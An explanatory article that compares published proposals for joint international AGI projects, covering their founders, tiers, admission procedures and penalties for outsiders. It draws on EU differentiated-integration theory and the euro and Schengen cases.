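# Tiered membership and staged accession in joint AGI projects

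## What a joint AGI project is and how its membership can be arranged

A joint AGI project is a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and oversee. No such project exists as of December 2026. Researchers have published designs that differ on which states would belong, ranging from a small group of allies to every state. Some designs between these extremes use tiered membership, which gives different classes of states different rights and duties. Others use staged accession, in which a state enters in steps and gains rights at each step once it meets stated conditions. Supporters of these intermediate designs hope to draw in states that would otherwise stay outside and perhaps build a rival system. A sceptic may answer that lesser classes of membership only give exclusion a legal form.

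### Basic terms

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, uses a strict definition of AGI. To qualify, a system or set of systems must be able to do practically every economically useful task that people do, at lower cost than the people who do it now, including experts.

Today's leading AI models are large networks of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls these strengths by their usual name, weights. The weights make up the trained model and are stored as a long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards.

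Compute means the chips, software and infrastructure needed to train and run a model, or the amount of calculation involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier training run is the training of a model at or near the largest scale of its time. That definition is too imprecise for a treaty, so drafters use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs approval. Forethought's draft sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP and lets the project change it as algorithms improve.

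A state can also use a model without holding its weights. With access through an application programming interface (API), the user sends requests over a network to a model on the provider's computers and receives the answers. The provider can limit or end this service. But according to the safety report, nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. A joint project could therefore cut off a state that had API access, but not one that already held a copy of the weights.

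### A closed core or a body open to all

The members that build the system and hold most of the votes form the core. An outsider is any state without full membership, even if it has a lesser status.

Limiting a joint project to a small group of allies is meant to make it faster, more secret and easier to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies because these countries are the main or only producers of the most advanced chips and together have a clear lead in talent. Forethought expects a small group to reach agreement faster. It also warns that additional participants could weaken information security, and it would start with states that already share sensitive information. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Brundage gives a safety argument for a long lead,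 reasoning that a project far ahead of all others could take its time when a safety problem came up, and that a small rival could not catch up even by disregarding safety altogether.

Limiting membership to a small group makes the project less legitimate and leaves rivals outside it. Forethought concedes that its own list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control at all. Brundage instead starts from the moral premise that everyone deserves a share of the technology's benefits because everyone bears its risks, and that the project should answer to all of humanity. States left outside may also race, spy or steal weights. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, write that a club of like-minded countries decides more easily but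 may find it harder to enlist others later. Plans for staged accession assume that this difficulty is manageable.

A joint project could instead be open to all states. Forethought grants that a UN-led global project would be more legitimate than its own plan and more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of racing or conflict. But it also considers the global project less feasible, with more concessions to authoritarian governments and a danger of stalemate in the Security Council. Ho and colleagues doubt that a project could give a broad coalition advanced general-purpose systems without also spreading dangerous capabilities.

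Requiring universal participation gives bargaining power to any state that holds out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that restricts AI development until its signatories have set up a global project, which would take perhaps unprecedented coordination. If the treaty ends only when a particular state has joined the project, that state can keep the restrictions in force for everyone by staying out.

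Existing AI bodies fall at various points between the extremes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes "values-gated" institutions, which require members to share common values, from "universal-open" ones, which seek the widest coalition even if its members share only minimal norms. These bodies mostly discuss, advise or make rules, so they can add a member at little risk. A project that holds the weights of an AGI system takes a security risk with every admission, so the openness of existing bodies is weak evidence about what its founders would accept.

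### Five choices in any middle design

Brundage favours a coalition that starts small and grows steadily, which he calls a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and manage together. He warns that the name leaves most of the important questions open, including how many countries would take part and what would persuade them to join. Even with a complete list of members, a project would still have five choices to make about membership.

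One choice is which tiers to have. A tier is a class of states with the same rights and duties. Forethought's plan has founding members, later members that buy shares, non-members in "good standing", and everybody else. Non-members in good standing keep to agreed limits and receive benefits in return. A design is concentric if each wider circle of states has fewer rights and usually fewer duties.

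Each tier then needs defined terms covering votes, profits, chips, technology and promises. Brundage mentions several levels of access to the technology: rate-limited remote access to the strongest system, freer access to weaker versions, weaker models in secure data centres around the world, and open publication of weights. A tier's title can be a poor guide to its value. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a plan in which the United States would run the project from day to day and the other countries would meaningfully influence only a small number of decisions. A full member of such a project might control very little, and an outsider with generous API access might get nearly as much practical use from the system.

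Applicants have more control over some conditions for moving between tiers than over others. Conditionality, which makes a reward depend on a change in the applicant's conduct or law, works only where the applicant can make that change. A government can stop frontier training runs on its territory or pay a subscription, but it cannot change its country's location. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces membership of several existing AI frameworks to advanced economic status or geographical position. Applicants only partly control whether they meet a "shared values" condition, since a state can work towards those values but the existing members judge whether it has met the condition. Limits on training are easier to verify, at least for now. Ho and colleagues note that advanced AI depends on large computing resources, which may make significant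 efforts easier to track.

Someone also has to decide on each change in membership. Many organisations have an open-door rule, which can mean either that any state meeting the conditions may apply or, more strongly, that the organisation must admit it. Forethought's draft treaty comes close to the stronger version, because rejecting an applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the vote. The United States, with its planned 52%, could not reject an applicant alone, and the other members could not do so without the United States. If admission required two-thirds instead, the United States could keep any country out by itself.

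The last choice is whether a state can lose its status. In Forethought's draft, the members also decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member is in good standing, and a country without good standing is excluded from all AI-related trade. This threat gives non-members a reason to keep their promises. But if the core can exclude a country for any reason, the status is worth less, because the benefits might stop after the non-member has already shut down its own laboratories.

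Tarvonia, an invented country, illustrates how much these choices matter. It has one large data centre and a company that trains models slightly behind the frontier. Projects A and B have the same nine founders, and both list Tarvonia as an associate. In both, Tarvonia has promised not to train any model above the compute threshold.

| Choice | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Members and associates | Members, candidates and associates; candidates attend meetings without a vote |
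| What an associate receives | API access at a price the members set | API access at the members' own price and a fixed share of profits |
| Conditions for moving up | "Shared values and mutual confidence" | Candidate after one year of clean data-centre inspections; member after a second clean year and a security law with listed contents |
| Who decides | All members unanimously, with no deadline | Inspectors certify; each move takes effect after six months unless two-thirds of the votes oppose it |
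| Loss of status | At any time, on 30 days' notice | Only after a finding of breach, with a right of reply |

Suppose that Tarvonia keeps its promise for three years. In Project A, one founder, whose companies compete with Tarvonia's, withholds its consent without giving a reason. Tarvonia remains an associate, with no frontier training programme and a contract that can end in a month. In Project B, the same founder would need two-thirds of the votes to block Tarvonia, and Tarvonia becomes a member if the founder doesn't get them.

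Project B has a drawback for its founders, however. Inspectors can establish what runs in a data centre, but they are much less able to certify that a government will keep the project's secrets from a third country. Project B would still admit a government without that assurance unless a large majority objected in time. A cautious founder might prefer Project A for this reason alone, even if it did not want to exclude Tarvonia permanently.

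### Two tests

An outsider counts as persuaded if it accepts limits or joins when it otherwise would not have. Many signatories would fail this test because they would have stayed within the limits anyway. The safety report estimates that the resources for developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. A government that could never have raised that money gives up nothing by promising not to train such a system, whereas Tarvonia gives up a good deal. The test does not require goodwill, so a state that accepts limits because it fears losing AI-related trade counts as much as one that hopes for a share of the profits.

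An international body can persuade states to adopt its standards without making them members. Ho and colleagues give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Many states, including some that are not full members, adopt its standards because they see doing so as in their own interest.

A design formalises exclusion if applicants cannot complete the route to membership that exists on paper, or if the lower tier is permanent. Some signs of this are visible in the treaty text, such as a condition that no applicant could meet by its own efforts, or a veto that can be used without giving reasons. Other signs appear only in practice. Ten years without a promotion, despite qualified applicants, would be strong evidence of exclusion, but one year would be very little.

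A joint project can persuade a state to accept its terms while also formalizing that state's exclusion. For example, a state may give up frontier training in exchange for API access and keep to the agreement for decades without ever moving closer to full membership. Conversely, a route to membership that any applicant could complete will attract no one if membership offers too little.

### What evidence there is

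No joint AGI project has yet admitted or refused anyone, so the evidence on both tests must come from written proposals, older organisations with comparable rules, and looser AI groupings.

The closest existing venture is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier AI models that should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the first phase is to raise over €1 billion in resources, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering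 support. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

EFAI's announced research areas are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery, and do not include AGI. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also stresses work beyond today's large language models. The public consortium behind the laboratory is to be open to other states. However, the founders have not yet set the licences for the laboratory's results, models and weights, so a government cannot tell how much it would lose by staying out.

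Other groupings of 2026 require less of their participants and build nothing together. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November governments and seven companies backed a call from Paris for independent assessments and better reporting of incidents, which remains open to new supporters. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, so a government that signs takes on almost no obligation.

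## Who is in and who can join under the published proposals

Four of the six main proposals would penalise states that stay outside, chiefly by cutting off their supply of advanced chips. The other two, which would rely on the appeal of membership alone, are the only ones that leave out the United States, the country with the most power to withhold chips. Some proposals set out an admission procedure, while others offer outsiders only a promise.

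### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI development. MAGIC's member states would ban every other training run above a compute threshold and require cloud-computing companies to prevent such runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, lists MAGIC among several proposals with concrete measures, unlike the many existing initiatives that rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

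Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project with an initial coalition of supporters. They also describe how the project could start without a treaty, with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development adopting national moratoriums and later building an international agreement on them. China would help write the rules if it were among the champions, but may face rules that others have already written if the United States starts with its allies.

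In either case the founders would have to promise, early and credibly, that all other nations can take part, partly for fairness and partly because a ban works better when more states enforce it. But the paper contains no admission procedure, and such a promise is hard to believe without one. An applicant would want to know at least who decides on its application and by when.

Joining MAGIC would not give a state access to its laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that wide inclusion may weaken security, so they propose broad participation in the ban but limited participation in the most advanced research. The project would choose researchers for their expertise, after security checks, with as much international representation as possible. It would also vet findings before passing them to scientists in member states. An ordinary member would therefore get a share of the benefits, starting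 with scientific results such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. MAGIC formally has one class of member, but the states whose scientists work in the laboratory would know far more than the rest.

A treaty does not bind a state that has not signed it, so the members would press non-signatories through export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment. The same controls would apply to signatories that broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. In response to the objection that a single centre could slow safety research, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Several members could then each host a laboratory, but security and control would be somewhat weaker.

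### Allies who control the chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that companies keep developing frontier systems under national laws that follow common standards, instead of anyone building AGI jointly. Member states would share the benefits with countries that don't build such systems, and would coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

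Membership would be open to "most states" that accept the whole package. "Most" allows for refusals, and O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should qualify. Some poorer countries feel that comparable programmes for nuclear technology fell short of their promises, and China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. O'Keefe therefore wants the likely recipients to take part from the beginning and lead in deciding which benefits would make the agreement attractive.

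Members that broke the standards would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Non-members could develop or obtain high-risk systems only on conditions that the members set. O'Keefe compares the arrangement's likely early form with COCOM, the committee that coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

China is the hard case because it is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the allies. O'Keefe writes that if it succeeds, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China were admitted. China's best route to membership may therefore be to overcome the export controls first. This gives its government a reason to speed up chip production, which a condition for entry should discourage.

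O'Keefe himself raises two further difficulties. A recipient could take chips or model weights and then leave the agreement, so members would have to share benefits in forms that a defector could not keep. Governments might also enforce the rules less strictly on their own leading companies, or on systems they develop for national security, which would leave outsiders following rules that the core no longer applied to itself.

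In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more openly competitive strategy that includes an offer to outsiders. In the passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips. It uses AI to gain military superiority and offers benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) proposes a similar structure, in which an alliance of democracies builds superintelligence and shares its peaceful uses with a wider group of countries if they give up their own projects.

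A democracy outside Amodei's coalition could meet his condition without giving up much, but an autocracy could not. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a strategy of offering autocracies benefits so that they stop competing, then using AI to defeat their censorship, which would help to democratise them. An autocratic government that expected this would be accepting a threat to its own survival along with the benefits. The offer is therefore least attractive to autocracies, the governments that the coalition most wants to stop from competing.

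Amodei returned to the coalition in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), members would coordinate regulation, share chips and semiconductor technology among trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation is only a long-term aspiration. A Fudan University summary describes the coalition as built around the common values of the United States and its allies. With that kind of condition, existing members judge for themselves whether a candidate qualifies.

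Critics object to both the race and the choice of members. Tegmark argues that the strategy runs against US national security interests because no human would win a race to AGI between the United States and China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a *Current Affairs* article, argues that autocracy is internal to a country and that the better test is whether a state threatens others. Anthropic defends the preference for democracies by arguing that governments answerable to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. The lack of such checks in an autocracy is a reason to worry about surveillance and repression there, but it does not show that an autocracy is more likely to attack its neighbours. An autocratic government could also meet a test of conduct without giving up power.

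Ryan objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders, so verification has to reach wherever the risks are, including countries the members distrust. He adds that states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He notes that Amodei mentions the developing world only once in his essay, as a possible recipient of benefits. He answers the reply that biological and cyber rules are hard to verify by arguing that governments should therefore start designing the checks early.

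### Projects without a superpower

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area (EEA), plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It includes the last three from the start partly for their research and money, and partly to show later applicants that the admission criteria work in practice.

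Countries joining later could become full or partial members. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and cloud-based products. Both would pay, full members substantially more, and both would have to meet criteria fixed in advance. These might cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. A company from a full member country could lose access because of ties to a government that the project distrusts.

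Each applicant would have a champion, an existing member that guides it and acts as its main contact during the talks. The Centre for Future Generations takes this idea from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement that includes Singapore. The champion could not admit the applicant itself. Expansion could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The founders would agree on the exact threshold. If all 30 EEA states and the three partners founded the project and chose two-thirds, an applicant would need the support of 22 founders, so 12 could block it. The founders would keep their separate vote however many states joined later.

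The project could also withdraw a member's rights in stages, by suspending its vote, restricting its access to sensitive technology and finally expelling it for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the mission. States that never apply would face no penalty and might benefit, since the Centre for Future Generations would begin by publishing model weights and restrict access only as the models became more dangerous.

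*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. A partnership of bridge powers would exclude the United States and China because its purpose is to reduce its members' dependence on them.

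The memo does not list founding members. Its authors work in several European countries, Canada and South Korea, and include a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, so they evidently intend membership to extend beyond Europe. Participation would be flexible, from founding members to research partners, within limits set by national security. One option is to let members contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff, and to scale their access and licensing rights to their contributions. A country with little to contribute could then join but still receive little access and few licensing rights.

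Non-members would face no sanctions, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that wait may find it much harder to enter AI development later. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but caution that such figures are unreliable.

One objection is that bridge powers could save this money by using freely released models or by copying advances soon after others make them. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can forbid military or commercial uses, and that security agencies may stop the release of the most capable models. They add that using slightly worse models makes a country's whole economy less efficient. These are good reasons for a country to want its own model, but the partnership would still depend on the United States at the start because, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, getting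 enough computing power in practice means getting US-produced chips. The United States, which the partnership excludes, could therefore slow it down.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that states set up to run communications satellites. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but the plan is still the most detailed of the proposals on who can be a member.

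Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to chip production. Forethought proposes that a few of the other democracies form a coalition before making a deal with the United States. Together they would have more bargaining power, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or start a rival project.

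The founders would keep powers that later members could not get, even by investing more than a founder. All project data centres would be on the founders' territory, with half in the United States, and each founder's leadership would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These powers are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists.

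#### The route for later members

Any government or economic area that buys shares and accepts the rules could join afterwards. So could companies, which Forethought includes to raise capital and win over the private sector. Among companies, the draft treaty invites only those worth more than $1 trillion, and they would receive profits but no votes. A member country would receive profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips. In return, it would help finance the project and would carry out frontier training runs only with approval and under oversight.

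The legal criteria for joining are broad, but shares could run short. Later members could together buy 23% of all shares, in stages, and the draft reserves none of these for countries. If a government delayed, companies might buy much of what was on offer first.

Small investors would also have less say, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a seat would cost over $10 billion, more than most poor countries could afford, even though they could join the project.

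Tarvonia, the invented country with one large data centre, would have three choices. It could buy shares and become a member. It could remain outside in good standing if it verifiably avoided unapproved frontier training and did not attack member countries, by cyber or other means. It would then receive a small share of the project and limited use of its models, among other benefits. Or it could continue its training programme and lose all AI-related trade. Tarvonia would have to give up independent frontier training in either of the first two cases, so the added benefits of membership are votes, larger profits and chips.

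#### China and Taiwan

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China would instead be encouraged to join later, and Taiwan would stay out of the founding group to make this more likely.

Taiwan has a strong claim to be a founder under the plan's test. According to O'Keefe, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group only for diplomatic reasons. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It might pay less for its shares in return for providing chip factories.

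This concession would hurt Taiwan immediately, while China would have promised nothing in exchange. The founders would also need help from the government they had passed over, because the advantages Forethought lists for the United States include priority in the supply of chips and an expansion of TSMC's production. Taiwan could make its cooperation depend on better terms. But Beijing rejects arrangements that treat Taiwan as a sovereign state, so a founder's seat for Taiwan, with its own access to the kill switches, might rule out Chinese membership. Whether the concession is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely China is to join with and without it.

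To join, China would have to stop independent frontier training and accept oversight from an organisation in which the United States held a majority of the shares. It would gain a lawful supply of frontier chips, but its shares would have to come out of the 23% that other latecomers would also want. The penalty for refusing may put less pressure on China than on Tarvonia, because the United States and its allies already restrict China's access to advanced chips. Forethought would tighten these restrictions by having other countries agree not to supply states that are not in good standing, and it gives China and Russia as possible examples of such states. The plan thus treats China both as a future member, if its government decides to join, and as a likely target of sanctions, which could start on the project's first day.

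#### Objections and replies

Another objection to the plan, besides the charge that its founders are unrepresentative, is that the United States might prefer to build AGI alone. Forethought replies that partners would share the cost, bring talent and secure the supply of chips, and that the United States would give up little because it would still control most decisions. But each concession to Washington makes the project less attractive to other countries. Forethought still expects them to join, because the alternative is an American AGI over which they have no influence.

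Many of the threats and bargains in the plan look improbable today. Forethought responds that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first. It still has doubts about slow or poor decisions and the concentration of power in one project, compared with well-regulated private development. The note's author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

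*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that outsiders buy shares in an AGI company, so nobody would have to found an international project. Foreign investors would need money to buy in, but nobody would have to vote to admit them. However, the company would remain subject to the law of its home country. If that country were the United States, the government could block unsafe products, halt development and require technical staff to be vetted. Legal protections would make it difficult and damaging for any government to seize the company, but foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government to respect those protections.

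### The proposals compared

Only the Centre for Future Generations and Forethought describe how members would decide on an application. The Centre's CERN for AI would admit an applicant only if a supermajority voted in favor, while Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would admit an applicant unless a supermajority voted against it. Neither plan sets a deadline for the decision or gives the applicant a right of appeal.

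| Proposal | Founders | Who may join later, and on what terms | What non-members get | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Possibly the United States and China with supporters, or a few countries with national bans | All nations that join the ban; few researchers enter the laboratory | No share of the benefits, which go to signatories | Export controls on chips, designs and equipment |
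| Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe | The United States and democratic allies | Most states that accept the package; the place of non-democracies is open | High-risk systems only on the members' conditions | No access to frontier hardware; expulsion for members that break the standards |
| Amodei's 2024 coalition, as quoted in *The Hopium Wars* | Democracies | A widening group that supports the promotion of democracy receives benefits | Benefits only in exchange for support | Adversaries face blocked supplies and a militarily superior coalition |
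| CERN for AI, by the Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | Full or partial members that pay and meet set criteria; supermajority approval | Openly released models; some programmes open to their universities and companies | No penalty |
| The bridge-power partnership, by Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, with no fixed list | Flexible, from founding members to research partners; access may follow contributions | No defined benefits | No penalty, but entry may become harder with time |
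| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | Five Eyes states, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Countries and companies that buy shares and obey the rules, including China and Taiwan | In good standing: a share of profits, limited model access, trade and security promises | Exclusion from all AI-related trade |

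## Differentiated integration and when outsiders follow an inner group

Most published proposals start with a small group and expect other states to follow. The European Union has tried this repeatedly, with some members going ahead and the rest deciding later whether to join. Political scientists call this differentiated integration: members of one organisation take on different obligations, or take them on at different times. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, complain that the field has plenty of concepts but few theories and little systematic data.

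### Three forms

Stubb's *A Categorization of Differentiated Integration* (1996) provides the most widely used classification. Its three forms correspond to differences in time, space and matter, according to *Ever looser union* (Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger, 2011).

In a multi-speed arrangement, all states have the same goal but reach it at different dates. Bulgaria joined the EU in 2007 with the euro as a goal and adopted it in 2026. Variable geometry means lasting differences between groups of states. Members of the Schengen area have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders. The area includes Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, but not Ireland, which is an EU member. In an à la carte arrangement, each state picks the policies it wants. Denmark belongs to the EU's single market but has not adopted the euro, and it stayed out of EU defence policy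 until 2022.

Holzinger and Schimmelfennig object that the last two forms cannot be told apart by space and matter, because every such arrangement leaves out some territory and covers only some policies. They instead distinguish fixed membership, where a state belongs to the same circle for everything, from flexible membership, where it joins each arrangement separately. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI has a fixed inner circle, since later members can never obtain the founders' powers. The bridge-power partnership is more flexible because members could choose what to contribute and receive corresponding access.

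### Benefits that a group can withhold

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, asks when closer cooperation among willing states attracts the unwilling. He argues that this depends on what the cooperation produces. A benefit is excludable if participants can keep outsiders from enjoying it. It is a network good if each user gains when others join, as with a telephone system, and a rival good if one state's use leaves less for the rest.

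An inner group attracts outsiders most strongly when its benefit is both excludable and a network good. It attracts them least when the benefit is a common pool resource, which anyone can draw on but which shrinks with use. Four other types of good fall in between. Of the two properties, excludability matters more.

Tax harmonisation shows why the weakest case is so hard. If several states agree on a minimum tax rate, companies can move their profits to a state outside the agreement that charges less. That state gains by undercutting the others, and its gain grows as more states join the agreement. Kölliker describes tax harmonisation as extraordinarily difficult. He counts the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention on asylum claims as successes, and all three have strong features of excludable network goods.

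In a later book he tested the theory on 15 cases from the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s and found support for it. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig consider the book the most comprehensive study of the subject up to 2012, but point out that the theory does not account for ideology or for voters who force a government to stay out. They also describe a model by Jensen and Slapin in which the inner group drifts away from the others. Without the reluctant states, the remaining members can adopt more ambitious rules, which may make it harder for the outsiders to join later.

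### Starting with the most committed states

Kölliker's theory is about why outsiders would want to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, deal with the order in which an organisation should admit them. They argue that organisations that start small and grow later tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start with many members. Cooperation is deeper when members change their behaviour more, for example by cutting pollution more.

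*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution, state 11 wants the loosest, and the members set a single limit by majority vote. If all eleven states are members, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the first five are members, state 3 is in the middle and the limit is much stricter.

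Admitting the others later can preserve the strict limit. Suppose the five founders adopt state 3's limit and any change needs two-thirds of the votes, the majority that Downs and colleagues assume. States 6, 7 and 8 then join. Five of the eight members now want a looser limit, but their 62.5% of the votes is too little to change it. If state 9 also joins, six of the nine members want a looser limit, which is exactly the two-thirds they need. The founders should therefore keep state 9 waiting until it accepts stricter rules.

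This reasoning assumes that states can be ranked from more to less committed, that the founders can judge where an applicant stands, and that a vote binds the losers. It also assumes that every member must follow the same policy, which is the assumption Gilligan mainly disputes. Many treaties set different obligations for different states, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gas emissions.

In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a separate limit for each participant. In his numerical example, without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth, the least committed, would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. If the four exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5, and their own cooperation becomes shallower. Together they emit about 1.5 units instead of 0.8, because they no longer get a reduction from the fifth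 state in return for their own.

Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that the treaty fails for that round if any invited state rejects it, and he acknowledges that real treaties rarely work this way. Without this assumption, the fifth state would be better off outside, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade negotiations, raises the possibility that the trade-off is absent at the founding but appears later as an organisation that decides by consensus gains members.

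For a joint AGI project, the choice between the two models depends on which rules have to be identical for all members. Security rules for model weights have to be nearly identical, since one badly protected copy exposes every member. Payments and the frequency of inspections can vary by country. The case for starting with a small group is therefore stronger for the states that hold the weights than for those that only limit their own training runs. MAGIC already separates its laboratory from its ban in this way.

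### The euro, Schengen and Denmark

The euro seems at first to support both theories. Eleven of the EU's 15 members launched it in 1999, and Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area on 1 January 2026. The Brussels Times' *Bulgaria becomes 21st EU nation to adopt euro* (2026) reports that Bulgaria's central bank governor also gained a seat on the council that sets interest rates.

But none of the ten later members had refused the euro in 1999. Greece wanted it but did not yet meet the criteria. The other nine were still outside the EU and accepted the euro as a goal when they joined the EU. Bulgarian governments had been trying to adopt it since 2007, according to Republic World's *Bulgaria Adopts Euro, Becomes 21st Member of Currency Bloc* (2026).

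The United Kingdom, Denmark and Sweden were the only EU members that chose to stay out of the euro in 1999, and none of them has ever adopted it. Danish voters rejected it in 2000 and Swedish voters in 2003, and the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig conclude that the euro failed to attract the states with opt-outs even though it is an excludable network good, and they suggest that governments expected to lose referendums. The euro area's growth from 11 members to 21 is therefore poor evidence that an inner group can persuade unwilling outsiders to join.

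Six EU members remain outside the euro. Only Denmark has a legal right to stay out permanently. The other five, Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden, have committed to joining but have no deadline. Sweden has avoided the euro for more than 25 years by not entering the exchange-rate mechanism, which countries must join before adopting the euro. If a joint AGI project gave its candidates no deadline, they could likewise stay at the lower stage and keep its benefits for as long as they wanted.

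Bulgaria shows the opposite problem, in which a state meets the conditions at entry and then breaks them. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed disciplinary proceedings because Bulgaria's 2025 deficit was 3.5% of its economic output, above the EU's limit of 3%. *列国鉴丨记者观察：保加利亚能吃上欧元红利吗？* (姚, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, claims that the EU lowered its economic standards to keep Russian influence out of the Balkans. The deficit alone does not prove this claim, but it shows that a single check before entry is not enough.

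Schengen has a better record of attracting outsiders. Five of the European Community's ten members signed the original agreement in 1985, outside the Community's treaties, because the ten could not agree. According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's summary of a study by Thomas Gehring, the other members then had to accept the Schengen rules or give up on passport-free travel, since there was no other version to negotiate. Stricter checks at the area's outer borders also burdened them. States whose preferences were already fairly close to the rules therefore had a reason to join.

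Of the five states that did not sign the Schengen Agreement in 1985, Italy, Greece and Denmark later joined, although reluctance was not the only reason they had stayed out. The United Kingdom and Ireland never joined. Ireland's case shows that belonging to a smaller network can keep a state out of a larger one, because entering Schengen alone would have put its existing passport-free travel with the United Kingdom at risk.

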